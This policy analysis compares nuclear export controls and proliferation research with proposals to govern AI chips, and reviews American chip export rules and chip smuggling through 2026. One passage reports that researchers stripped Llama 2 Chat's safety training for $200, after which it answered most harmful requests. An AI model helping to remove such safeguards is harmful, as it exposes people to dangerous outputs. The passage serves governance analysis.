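### Governments that want weapons also look for help

Even with perfect records, researchers would face a harder problem, which statisticians call identification. A government determined to build a bomb will work hard at home and also look for foreign suppliers, so foreign help and weapons would be correlated even if the help had no effect.

An invented example shows how large the false effect could be. Suppose that 20 of 150 countries badly want nuclear weapons, and that 10 of those 20 will succeed with or without help. Suppliers choose 10 of the 20 at random and give them help that proves useless. On average, five of the 10 recipients will get the bomb, as will five of the other 140 countries. Recipients would be 14 times as likely to acquire weapons, even though the help had no effect.

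Fuhrmann found that suppliers favoured countries already pursuing weapons, so this problem is not just theoretical. Kroenig tried to deal with it by comparing only countries with weapons programmes, and by matching recipients with countries of similar wealth, industry and security. Matching makes the comparison fairer on the variables in the data, but the data include no measure of how badly a government wanted a bomb, which the governments that wanted one most had the best reason to hide.

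A comparison of recipients with other countries could also understate how much assistance can contribute to the spread of weapons. If suppliers refuse the customers they most distrust, the recipients will include many governments with little interest in weapons. Japan, for example, received French reprocessing technology and never pursued a weapon.

The same difficulty affects research on the NPT. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a government may join the treaty because it never wanted weapons, or it may have wanted them and changed course because of the treaty. The two cases look the same in the data. Of 13 statistical studies, six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

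CSIS considers a 2016 article by Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu the best attempt so far. They estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. The yearly chance of pursuing weapons was 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. Only a quite large hidden difference between the two groups would reverse that result, but CSIS does not think anyone can rule one out.

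Any future test of the NSG will face an especially awkward form of this problem. The 1992 rule limits most nuclear trade to buyers that accept full-scope safeguards, and governments that don't want weapons accept safeguards most readily. Trade under the rule would therefore look safe even if the rule had never changed any government's mind.

### Uncertain dates and weak predictions

Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complained that researchers rarely check their results against other reasonable dates for the start and end of weapons programmes. India exploded a device in 1974 but did not manufacture weapons until the late 1980s, so two careful researchers could date its acquisition more than ten years apart. Kroenig tested other acquisition dates and got similar results, so this criticism weakens his findings less than the small number of cases does.

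Miller's article shows how classifying one unclear case differently can change the results. Among countries that pursued weapons, four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without. North Korea was in the second group because construction of its only power reactors stopped before it acquired a bomb. Moving it to the first group changes the success rates to 50% and 29%, which looks like support for the traditional fear that energy programmes help countries acquire weapons. Neither difference is statistically significant. Miller's estimates for starting a weapons programme similarly depend on how Iran is classified, because its power reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began.

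Montgomery and Sagan also argued that the models leave out prestige and bureaucratic power, which are central to Sagan's own theory, and use poor proxies for other concepts. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, give trade as an example. Researchers have tested Solingen's theory by measuring how much a country trades, and Kroenig found no effect. But her theory concerns the economic strategy a ruling coalition chooses. South Korea's Park Chung-hee turned towards exports in 1964, when his country still traded very little, so the usual measure would have misclassified him.

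In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) used three methods to test 31 variables that earlier studies had found important. He re-estimated each variable's effect alongside many different combinations of the others to see whether the effect held up. He also fitted a model to some of the cases and used it to predict the rest. Finally, he used random forests, a machine-learning method that repeatedly divides the data into groups, to look for complicated patterns.

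Most of the 31 variables did not strongly explain past cases, and even more failed to improve the predictions. Because so few states have acquired nuclear weapons, a model that fits past cases well may reflect the peculiarities of Israel or Pakistan rather than a general pattern, and so predict badly. Bell concluded that the findings were more tentative than scholars usually realised.

Solingen and Malnight agree with most of this but caution that a weak correlation does not prove a factor has no influence, because the measure may be poor or the factor may work indirectly. They also defend detailed case comparisons, the method behind Solingen's own theory, so they have some stake in the failure of statistical methods.

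### Setting the statistics beside the histories

The statistical studies mainly add cases in which nuclear assistance or power reactors did not lead to a bomb. Histories of Israel and Pakistan make foreign help look decisive, but Kroenig lists eight countries that received sensitive help and still have no bomb, and Miller adds 28 that built or inherited power reactors without pursuing one. Help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design probably makes a bomb more likely, since both the statistical association and the detailed histories support this, but nobody has shown by how much.

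Kroenig found that countries with foreign help on ordinary reactors were no more likely to get nuclear weapons. This can be true even though India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in CIRUS, a Canadian reactor, since one country may misuse a reactor while most do not. CIRUS also came without safeguards, and Kroenig's measure puts it in the same category as a fully inspected power station. For supplier governments, the difference in safeguards matters most, because safeguards are the part they can control.

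Kroenig's article and the histories disagree more seriously about motives. The article mentions Argentina and South Korea among countries that showed an interest in nuclear weapons, received no sensitive assistance and never acquired the weapons, which implies that lack of help held them back. The histories give politics a much larger role. Argentina built an enrichment plant on its own and stopped after it returned to civilian rule and reached an agreement with Brazil, and South Korea stopped under pressure from the United States, which protected it. The histories are the better guide here because they record what the governments were deciding at the time.

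Kroenig's text says that suppliers repeatedly turned Egypt away and that its nuclear programme remained rudimentary as a result, but his table lists Egypt as receiving French help with reprocessing in 1980. He may have thought the help too slight to matter. But the model includes only whether a country had received help, so Egypt counts as much as Israel.

Kemp's survey conflicts with Kroenig's results less than it appears to. Kemp counted countries that built enrichment plants, many of which never wanted a bomb, while Kroenig counted countries that acquired weapons. Outside help may also speed up a program that a country could have completed alone.

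The supply-side and demand-side explanations also depend on each other more than one would expect from the debate between them. Sagan argued in 2010 that separating them had drawn attention away from how technology and political decisions affect each other. Fuhrmann's finding about security threats is an example, because civil nuclear assistance was most strongly linked to weapons where a government already had a reason to want them.

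The statistical studies are least informative about smuggling. Kroenig counted only help from states, which excludes the Urenco designs that Khan stole for Pakistan, the German specialists who went to Iraq, and dual-use goods from private companies. The country-by-year tables therefore omit the things that ordinary export licensing exists to stop.

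## The argument that AI compute can be governed like nuclear material

Several proposals for governing advanced AI borrow the nuclear suppliers' basic idea of setting conditions on the supply of a physical input that a dangerous technology requires. For AI, that input is compute, the processing power used to train and run models, which comes mainly from specialised chips. In 2023 OpenAI suggested that AI might need an agency like the IAEA. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, replied that the nuclear model was a poor fit, and the argument has continued since.

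### Training compared with enrichment

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, was the first paper to state the analogy in full. It describes three technical inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. During training, chips run the algorithms on the data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who obtains data or an algorithm can copy it almost for free, but a chip is a physical object, so only one company can use it at a time, and whoever holds it can unplug it.

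Chips also have a known performance, which makes computing power easy to count. Large numbers of them are hard to hide, since a cluster of 20,000 leading chips needed more than 25 megawatts of electricity, not counting cooling. Very few companies can make these chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the American company Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics chips in data centres, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

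The analogy compares enriching uranium with training an AI model. Mines and mills turn uranium ore into a concentrate, which an enrichment plant turns into reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, weapons material. Factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model that may or may not have dangerous capabilities. Both processes are expensive and slow, and outsiders can measure how far enrichment has gone by the share of uranium-235, and how far training has gone by the number of arithmetic operations.

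Sastry and colleagues admit that the match is inexact, because a chip processes data rather than being processed itself. They say a chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. This correction matters more than they suggest. The safeguards system is the relevant precedent if chips resemble enriched uranium, but if they resemble centrifuges, the precedent is A.Q. Khan's smuggling network and the countries that built their own machines, which is much less encouraging. Chips do have one large advantage over centrifuges for export control, because no ordinary workshop can make an advanced chip, whereas Kemp thinks ordinary workshops in most countries could make a basic centrifuge.

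### Proposals for a chip treaty or suppliers' group

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a set of institutions based on the analogy. His Secure Chips Agreement copies Article III of the NPT. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. A government in good standing would know about the largest training runs on its territory and make sure that the developers had assessed the risks and protected the weights from theft.

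He proposes to build the agreement in four stages:

- Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and sellers report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start.
- Suppliers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors check a random sample.
- Manufacturers build in security features, such as a way to confirm where a chip is.
- Members withhold the chips from countries that do not take part in the agency.

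Belfield thinks the agreement needs active support from only a few producers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He argues that once they had regulated their own companies, they would not want to sell to a "compute haven" that undercut them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium" and cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a precedent. Sellers would apply for a licence naming the chips and the recipient, and trusted buyers would report every resale. Officers would visit data centres, cameras would confirm that the chips were still there, and the disposal of old chips would be verified.

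These controls are aimed mainly at terrorists and small pariah states. For rivalry between great powers, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence, with each side able to sabotage the other's most threatening projects. China would then be a natural partner in keeping chips from terrorists, but the paper's example of smuggling is a Singapore facility that illegally sends chips to China. The Soviet Union was once in a similar position, helping to found the NSG while CoCom, the Western allies' export control group, restricted what it could buy. Governments managed this by keeping nonproliferation and restrictions on a rival in separate bodies, and they might have to do the same for chips.

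In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose the most extensive controls. They want governments to be able to halt any training run above a set amount of compute, whoever is running it. A Chip Producers Alliance would set production quotas for its members, as the oil exporters' group OPEC does, and a separate body would limit how many chips each buyer could have. The NSG has never limited what its members make for themselves. Quotas would restrict the suppliers' own industries as well as their customers', so governments would probably find them much harder to accept than export rules.

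A later review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), accepts the main parallels with nuclear material. It also finds useful models in chemical weapons inspections and in financial regulation, where banks check their customers much as cloud companies might.

### The two inputs side by side

| Property | Fissile material | AI chips | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | No nuclear weapon works without it | The most capable models need huge numbers; some specialised models need few | Fissile material |
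| Scarcity | Few states can make it | Few companies can make the best ones | About equal |
| Detectability | Radioactive, but a small centrifuge plant is easy to hide | Large data centres are visible; chips in transit are not | Depends on the place |
| Countability | Inspectors weigh and sample it | Separate objects with known performance | About equal |
| Concentration of suppliers | 11 countries had an operating enrichment plant in 2025 | One company dominates several steps | Chips |
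| Civilian demand | Mainly power stations and research reactors | Almost every industry | Fissile material |
| Useful life | Decades or longer | A few years at the leading edge | Chips, at the leading edge |
| Copying the product | Impossible | A model copies as a file | Fissile material |

Supporters of the analogy emphasize the concentration of suppliers most. Sastry and Belfield both note that each dual-use good on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chip production have only one. The comparison is accurate, but it favors compute because dual-use goods are the part of nuclear trade that suppliers have found hardest to control. Concentration can also disappear. Until the early 1970s the United States was almost the only exporter of enriched uranium outside the Soviet bloc, and it lost that position once European plants opened.

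Civilian demand is the more serious problem. Enriched uranium has few uses, but AI chips run search engines, translation, medical research and office software. The same chips can train a model one month and serve customers the next. According to estimates collected by Sastry and colleagues, most AI computing is used to run models rather than train them. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that manufacturers make millions of these chips a year and that the chips are easy to transport.

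Supporters reply that their controls would not cover consumer electronics. Belfield cites an estimate that only about one in 400,000 chips is a most advanced AI chip. But a cloud company and a secret military project could still order the same chips. Under the Office of Technology Assessment's test for dual-use goods, an AI chip is closer to a machine tool than to a reprocessing plant, so suppliers would depend heavily on judging the buyer before shipment.

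Inspecting chips would also require different methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that border officials can detect nuclear material by its radiation but have no equivalent for chips. IAEA inspectors traced Libya's centrifuges partly by the uranium particles on them, whereas a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has not. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what its computers are doing. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, where a late answer would suggest that the chip was busy with something undeclared. Sastry and colleagues list trustworthy verification among the problems researchers still need to solve.

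The short useful life of chips helps the supplier. Weapons-grade uranium lasts almost indefinitely, so a government that gets enough of it no longer needs the seller. Chips fall behind within a few years, and Belfield argues that a company competing at the leading edge has to keep buying new ones, which lets suppliers enforce their terms repeatedly. However, although old chips are a handicap in a race against better-equipped rivals, they can still produce any result they could when new, and better algorithms let them do more.

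### A model can leave as a file

A country that gives away uranium no longer has it, but a developer still has a model's weights after publishing them or having them stolen. Whoever has a copy does not need the thousands of chips used to train the model. Sastry and colleagues regard this as a significant limit on the analogy and see no obvious nuclear parallel.

Khan's customers received secret centrifuge drawings too, but the drawings left them with years of engineering, which Libya never completed. A stolen model works as soon as someone loads it onto suitable computers, and Sastry and colleagues suggest that running a single copy might take only a few dozen chips.

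Safety training does not solve this, because anyone with the weights can change them. Meta tested its Llama 2 Chat model for safety before publishing the weights. Sastry and colleagues recount that researchers then removed the safeguards with one graphics chip and $200, and the altered model answered the vast majority of harmful requests.

Most of the proposals therefore add protection for the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues treat information security as a separate task alongside controlling chips, and Belfield would make it a condition of access to chips. Belfield wrote that no company had yet reached the third of the five security levels that the research institute RAND had defined for model weights. That level would be likely to keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

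Access to chips would still matter after someone stole an AI model, because a thief with a few dozen chips could run only a few copies of it. That would limit a fraud or hacking campaign that needed thousands of copies working at once, but it would do little to stop someone who needed a single good answer, such as the design of a dangerous virus.

### Better algorithms need fewer chips

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. The amount of fissile material in a weapon has changed far less, and the IAEA still plans its inspections around roughly the same amounts of plutonium and uranium as in the 1970s.

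Suppose a model with some worrying ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train. A 2023 American executive order, since rescinded, used that figure as the level above which developers had to report. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the same result takes a third as much compute after one year, a ninth after two and a twenty-seventh after three:

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations

The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), puts the improvement at about 400% a year, which would be a fivefold gain if he means an increase of 400%.

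| Yearly gain | Where it comes from | Operations needed after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | Slow end of Ho's range | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2.8 times | Ho's central estimate | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | Round figure used above | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 times | Ball, close to the fast end of Ho's range | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 8.0 × 10²³ |

After three years, the requirement has fallen to between about a sixth and less than a hundredth of the original. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so the rate could differ for a particular dangerous skill.

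The effect on detection is easier to see in chips and power. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and training lasts 90 days, the original run needs about 32,000 chips, which would draw some 41 megawatts at the rate in Sastry's example. Three years later, at the threefold rate, the same result needs about 1,200 chips and 1.5 megawatts, less than the four megawatts that Union Carbide's analysts estimated in 1960 for a small, secret centrifuge plant.

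Computation is also getting cheaper. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that the amount a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years. Combined with the threefold gain in algorithms, that would cut the cost of the original result by a factor of roughly 60 to 75 in three years.

Regulators could lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel do this regularly, based on tests of what newer models can achieve with less compute. But each reduction brings in smaller data centres and more companies, so the rule becomes more expensive to enforce and loses the advantage of covering only a few giant firms. Some specialised models might still fall below the threshold. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train.

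Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models keep improving too. They report that the compute used to train notable models had been doubling about every six months. If that continued, a leading training run would grow from 10²⁶ operations to about 6.4 × 10²⁷ in three years, while the earlier run's results became cheap to reproduce. Chip controls could then keep a country or company behind the leaders, but not below any fixed level of ability for long.

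How much a delay matters depends on the kind of danger. In a military or economic contest, being three years behind may be a serious disadvantage. But a model that can help an amateur start an epidemic is dangerous even when better models exist. Nuclear weapons are dangerous in the same way, because a bomb of 1945 design would still destroy a city. Leading developers might use their lead to prepare defences, such as better detection of new diseases, but the control would only give them time to do so.

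The centrifuge eroded nuclear controls in a similar way, but over decades, which gave governments time to add inspections and new rules. If the compute needed for a given result fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 240 in five years.

### Selling on conditions and refusing to sell

Nuclear suppliers mostly allow trade and attach conditions to it. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that the United States has nuclear cooperation with nearly 50 countries on such terms. American chip controls, by contrast, mostly deny the best chips to named countries, China above all, whatever the buyer promises.

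A government that can get chips by accepting inspection risks losing access to them if it cheats, while one that cannot get them on any terms has a strong reason to smuggle them or build its own industry, even if its plans are entirely civilian. India's experience after 1974 is a warning, since inspectors could not enter the power reactors it built without foreign help.

Belfield is aware of this and presents his agreement as an improvement, because it would give excluded countries a way back in if they could verify their assurances. But he expects China would probably not belong to the agency that set the standards, because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the existing controls and Western fears of espionage. If so, China, the largest excluded customer, might see little practical difference.

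A group of only the five producers and their allies would resemble CoCom more than the NSG. The NSG included the Soviet Union and France from the start because either could have undercut the other members from outside the group. By the same reasoning, a chip group would want China to join before Chinese companies could export advanced chips in quantity, but none of the three proposals starts with China as a member.

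Export conditions also require the buyer to promise something definite. Nuclear safeguards can rely on a physical difference between reactor fuel and weapons material, which inspectors measure. Klyman and Piliero argue that AI has no such line between civil and military use. Belfield acknowledges that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so he uses the amount of compute as a proxy for capability. A buyer could promise to declare every training run above a compute threshold, but that would cover the size of a project and reveal little about its purpose.

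Like the NPT, Belfield's scheme offers countries something in return for restraint, since his agency would share the benefits of AI as well as check compliance. He expects complaints that the agreement allows some countries a dangerous capability and denies it to others, and he names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might object. Nuclear suppliers have faced the same complaint for fifty years, even though they can cite Article IV of the NPT.

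### The sceptics' case and the replies to it

According to Sastry and colleagues, Stewart objects that governments built the nuclear rules over decades, in response to crises, and ended up with a patchwork rather than a coherent standard. The main changes did follow India's test, the discovery of Iraq's programme and the exposure of Khan's network. AI governance that developed the same way would arrive after a disaster and might leave large gaps.

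Sastry and colleagues argue that governments should act early because nobody can recall model weights once they are published. This is a good reason to want early rules, but it does not make governments more likely to adopt them. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped to deliver Covid-19 vaccines within a year, as proof that governments can move fast. They concede that it was a national effort in an emergency, when almost everyone wanted the same result.

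The archives suggest a more modest reply. Officials had proposed supplier talks before India's test and wider controls before Iraq's programme came to light, and each crisis created the political support those proposals had lacked. Detailed proposals for chip controls could be useful in the same way, even if no government adopts them now.

Other critics think the comparison itself does harm. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that treating AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons distorts the debate about regulation. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that the nuclear framing inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. These are fair criticisms of anyone who offers an IAEA for AI as a complete answer. They apply less to Sastry and Belfield,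 who limit their proposals to the largest systems and say that other uses of AI need other rules.

Ball agrees with supporters of chip controls that the most advanced AI needs the most advanced chips, and he thought in 2025 that American controls had worked reasonably well. But he argues that denying China chips gives it a reason to build a separate chip industry, which he considers inevitable, and that the controls will lose their force once that industry exists. He also points out that within about two years a policy meant to cover a narrow range of products had grown into rules for data centres and chip exports around the world.

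Belfield answers that the incentive to build a rival industry already exists under the current controls, and that in 2024 success still looked years or decades away. The two positions are fairly close. If Chinese independence is inevitable but ten years off, suppliers have ten years of influence, roughly what nuclear export controls achieved in their better cases. Ball's stronger point is that every new restriction may shorten that period. This includes Belfield's own agreement if it adds location checks and other controls inside the chips, since even a buyer that means to obey the rules may prefer a supplier that sells chips without these controls.

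Ball also objects to monitoring inside the chip, because a device that lets officials see what a chip is computing would be a security weakness by design and, at worst, a means of watching all AI use. He expects some users to move to unmonitored hardware, especially as training models across scattered computers becomes easier. Sastry and colleagues share several of these worries and would restrict compute governance to industrial-scale systems, with methods that protect privacy. Those limits would help ordinary users, but some of the methods do not yet exist, and small clusters would be exempt even as better algorithms made them more capable.

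Ball also notes that leading supporters of the controls no longer expect them to stop China from training an advanced model. They hope to limit how widely China can use AI across its economy, which takes far more chips than a single training run. On that view, small failures undermine chip controls less than nuclear controls. A country with enough plutonium for its first few bombs has gained most of what the suppliers wanted to deny it, whereas a country with a few thousand smuggled chips still has far less computing power than one that can buy millions.

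## What chip export controls have done since 2022

The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. It has acted mostly alone, through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and nobody has tried a treaty on AI chips. Chinese developers say the restrictions have left them short of chips, but they have still trained models that were, by the most recent estimate, less than a year behind the leading American ones.

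### Four years of American rules

The October 2022 rule required a licence to export to China any chip that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. It also restricted chipmaking equipment. Nvidia soon offered China the A800 and H800, which computed as fast as the restricted chips they replaced but had slower connections. A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the limits to cover these chips too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computes much more slowly but has fast memory, so it is better at running models than at training them.

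| Date | Rule or decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking tools going to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Covers the A800 and H800, and more countries | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory and more tools | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing and a control on model weights | Tighter, but never enforced |
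| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Government says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Covers remote access and adds new licence countries | Tighter |

The Diffusion Rule would have exempted close allies, capped chip sales to most other countries and kept the ban on sales to rivals. It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration dropped the rule that month after protests from industry and allies. Early in 2026 officials drafted another rule that would have required licences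 for chip exports to most of the world, then withdrew it. Since November, no American export control has applied specifically to model weights.

The H200 decision came closest to the nuclear suppliers' practice of selling on conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait for their orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

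Several of these conditions keep exports from delaying American buyers' orders, whereas a nuclear condition of supply concerns what the buyer will do with the goods. The 50% limit rises whenever American companies buy more, so it does not set a fixed ceiling on China's computing power. Jennifer Tang and Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, cite an estimate that the limit would allow just under a million H200s. That was more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026 (Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*).

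### What happened to the H200s

China was reluctant to import Nvidia's H200 chips. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that Beijing began admitting some in August under its own import licences, but required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland. The allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips per company.

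Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter ending 25 October, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

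These figures are hard to reconcile. If the quarter's sales had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, but an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The revenue would cover fewer than 100,000 chips, which is consistent with the deliveries to the internet companies. The stock in Hong Kong must either include many chips that were not in that quarter's sales or be smaller than reported.

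### The rules in force in December 2026

Before 19 November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China or another restricted country, wherever that company was buying (Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026)). The latest rule, which took effect that day, keeps those requirements and adds three main controls.

- Exporters need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities.
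- They need one for any data centre in the world that gives companies from China and other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power.
- Chip factories need one before handing over certain advanced chips unless BIS recognises the designer as approved or authorised.

BIS added licence requirements for the five new countries because it thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted through them. Dubai and Malaysia played a similar part in the Khan network.

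According to the law firms, the November rule does not withdraw the H200 policy, so another exporter could presumably still apply. The rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule. This is unusual for an export rule and suggests that control of the policy had moved away from BIS.

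### Allied suppliers and American reversals

American controls would achieve little if China could buy the same equipment from the Netherlands or Japan. Both countries tightened their own controls in 2023, through rules that do not name China. In July, Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its controls under its foreign exchange and trade law. The Dutch government has never licensed the export to China of ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. In September 2023 it began to require licences for the more advanced of ASML's previous type of machine, under a provision of the EU's dual-use regulation that lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security.

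The delay between announcement and enforcement weakened the controls. Chinese factories bought the equipment they were still allowed to buy, and in the first half of 2024 China accounted for about half of ASML's machine sales.

Taiwan matters because it is home to TSMC, and South Korea because its companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. In June 2025 Taiwan began requiring exporters to get a licence to supply Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The main restriction on South Korean memory sales to China is American. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, and it applied this rule to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan from some of the controls it introduced that month because they had similar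 controls.

So the alliance depends on separate national laws and on an American threat to control the goods even if its allies do not. It has no common list of chipmaking equipment like the NSG's lists of nuclear goods, and the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot easily adopt one while Russia is a member. The Match Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, would increase the pressure on allies by requiring them to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

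No allied government has openly abandoned the controls since 2023. The United States has changed its policy more often than any other supplier. It banned H20 exports to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December 2025, the president announced that it would also allow exports of the H200, a chip about six times as powerful, along with a 25% payment to the American government. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

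These sales were legal, so they were not defection in the narrow sense, but they resemble the NSG's exemption for India. In both cases, the United States decided to supply a customer after doing more than any other government to persuade others to refuse it. Dutch ministers who have turned away business for ASML could reasonably ask why the United States allowed the chip sales.

China can also retaliate, as buyers of centrifuge parts never could, by restricting exports of minerals, including some that chipmakers need. After the November rule, its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire the same month.

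### Smuggled chips

Prosecutions show that smugglers move chips in large quantities. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over servers worth about $2.5 billion that were sold to a company in South-East Asia. The prosecutors allege that many of the servers went on to China.

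American officials are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, over suspected smuggling to China. The case has drawn more attention than any other but has not reached a court. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered questions from two House committees on 1 December 2026. He said in writing that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang accepted that some had ended up in China anyway (The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*).

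Nvidia's top lawyer testified the next day. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, came away thinking that the company's compliance had been suited to a maker of video-game chips (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)). Mast wants stricter laws and is not neutral, but export controls do depend on exporters questioning their customers, because licensing officers in Washington cannot visit every warehouse in Singapore.

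Estimates of the total vary widely. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. They had to work from reported cases and indirect evidence, so their estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling they assumed went unnoticed. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, based on sales contracts, company filings and people in the business. That figure is a minimum for one period and cannot be reliably scaled up to a year.

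Even the middle estimate is more than four times the number of chips needed for the 10²⁶-operation training run in the earlier example. But smuggled chips go to many buyers in small lots, and large training runs need thousands of chips in one place.

Smuggled chips are also more immediately useful to the buyer than smuggled nuclear parts were. Chinese engineers already know how to use Nvidia's chips, whereas Libya's did not know how to use their centrifuge parts. Chinese companies that buy smuggled chips lose the manufacturer's support and pay a middleman, which is an inconvenience for a large company and could be a serious burden for a small one.

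### Chips made in China

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion piece by a former congressman who opposes new controls, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025. In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. The two figures may not count the same products, and Huawei may have shipped chips from stock, but American officials may also have underestimated how many it could make.

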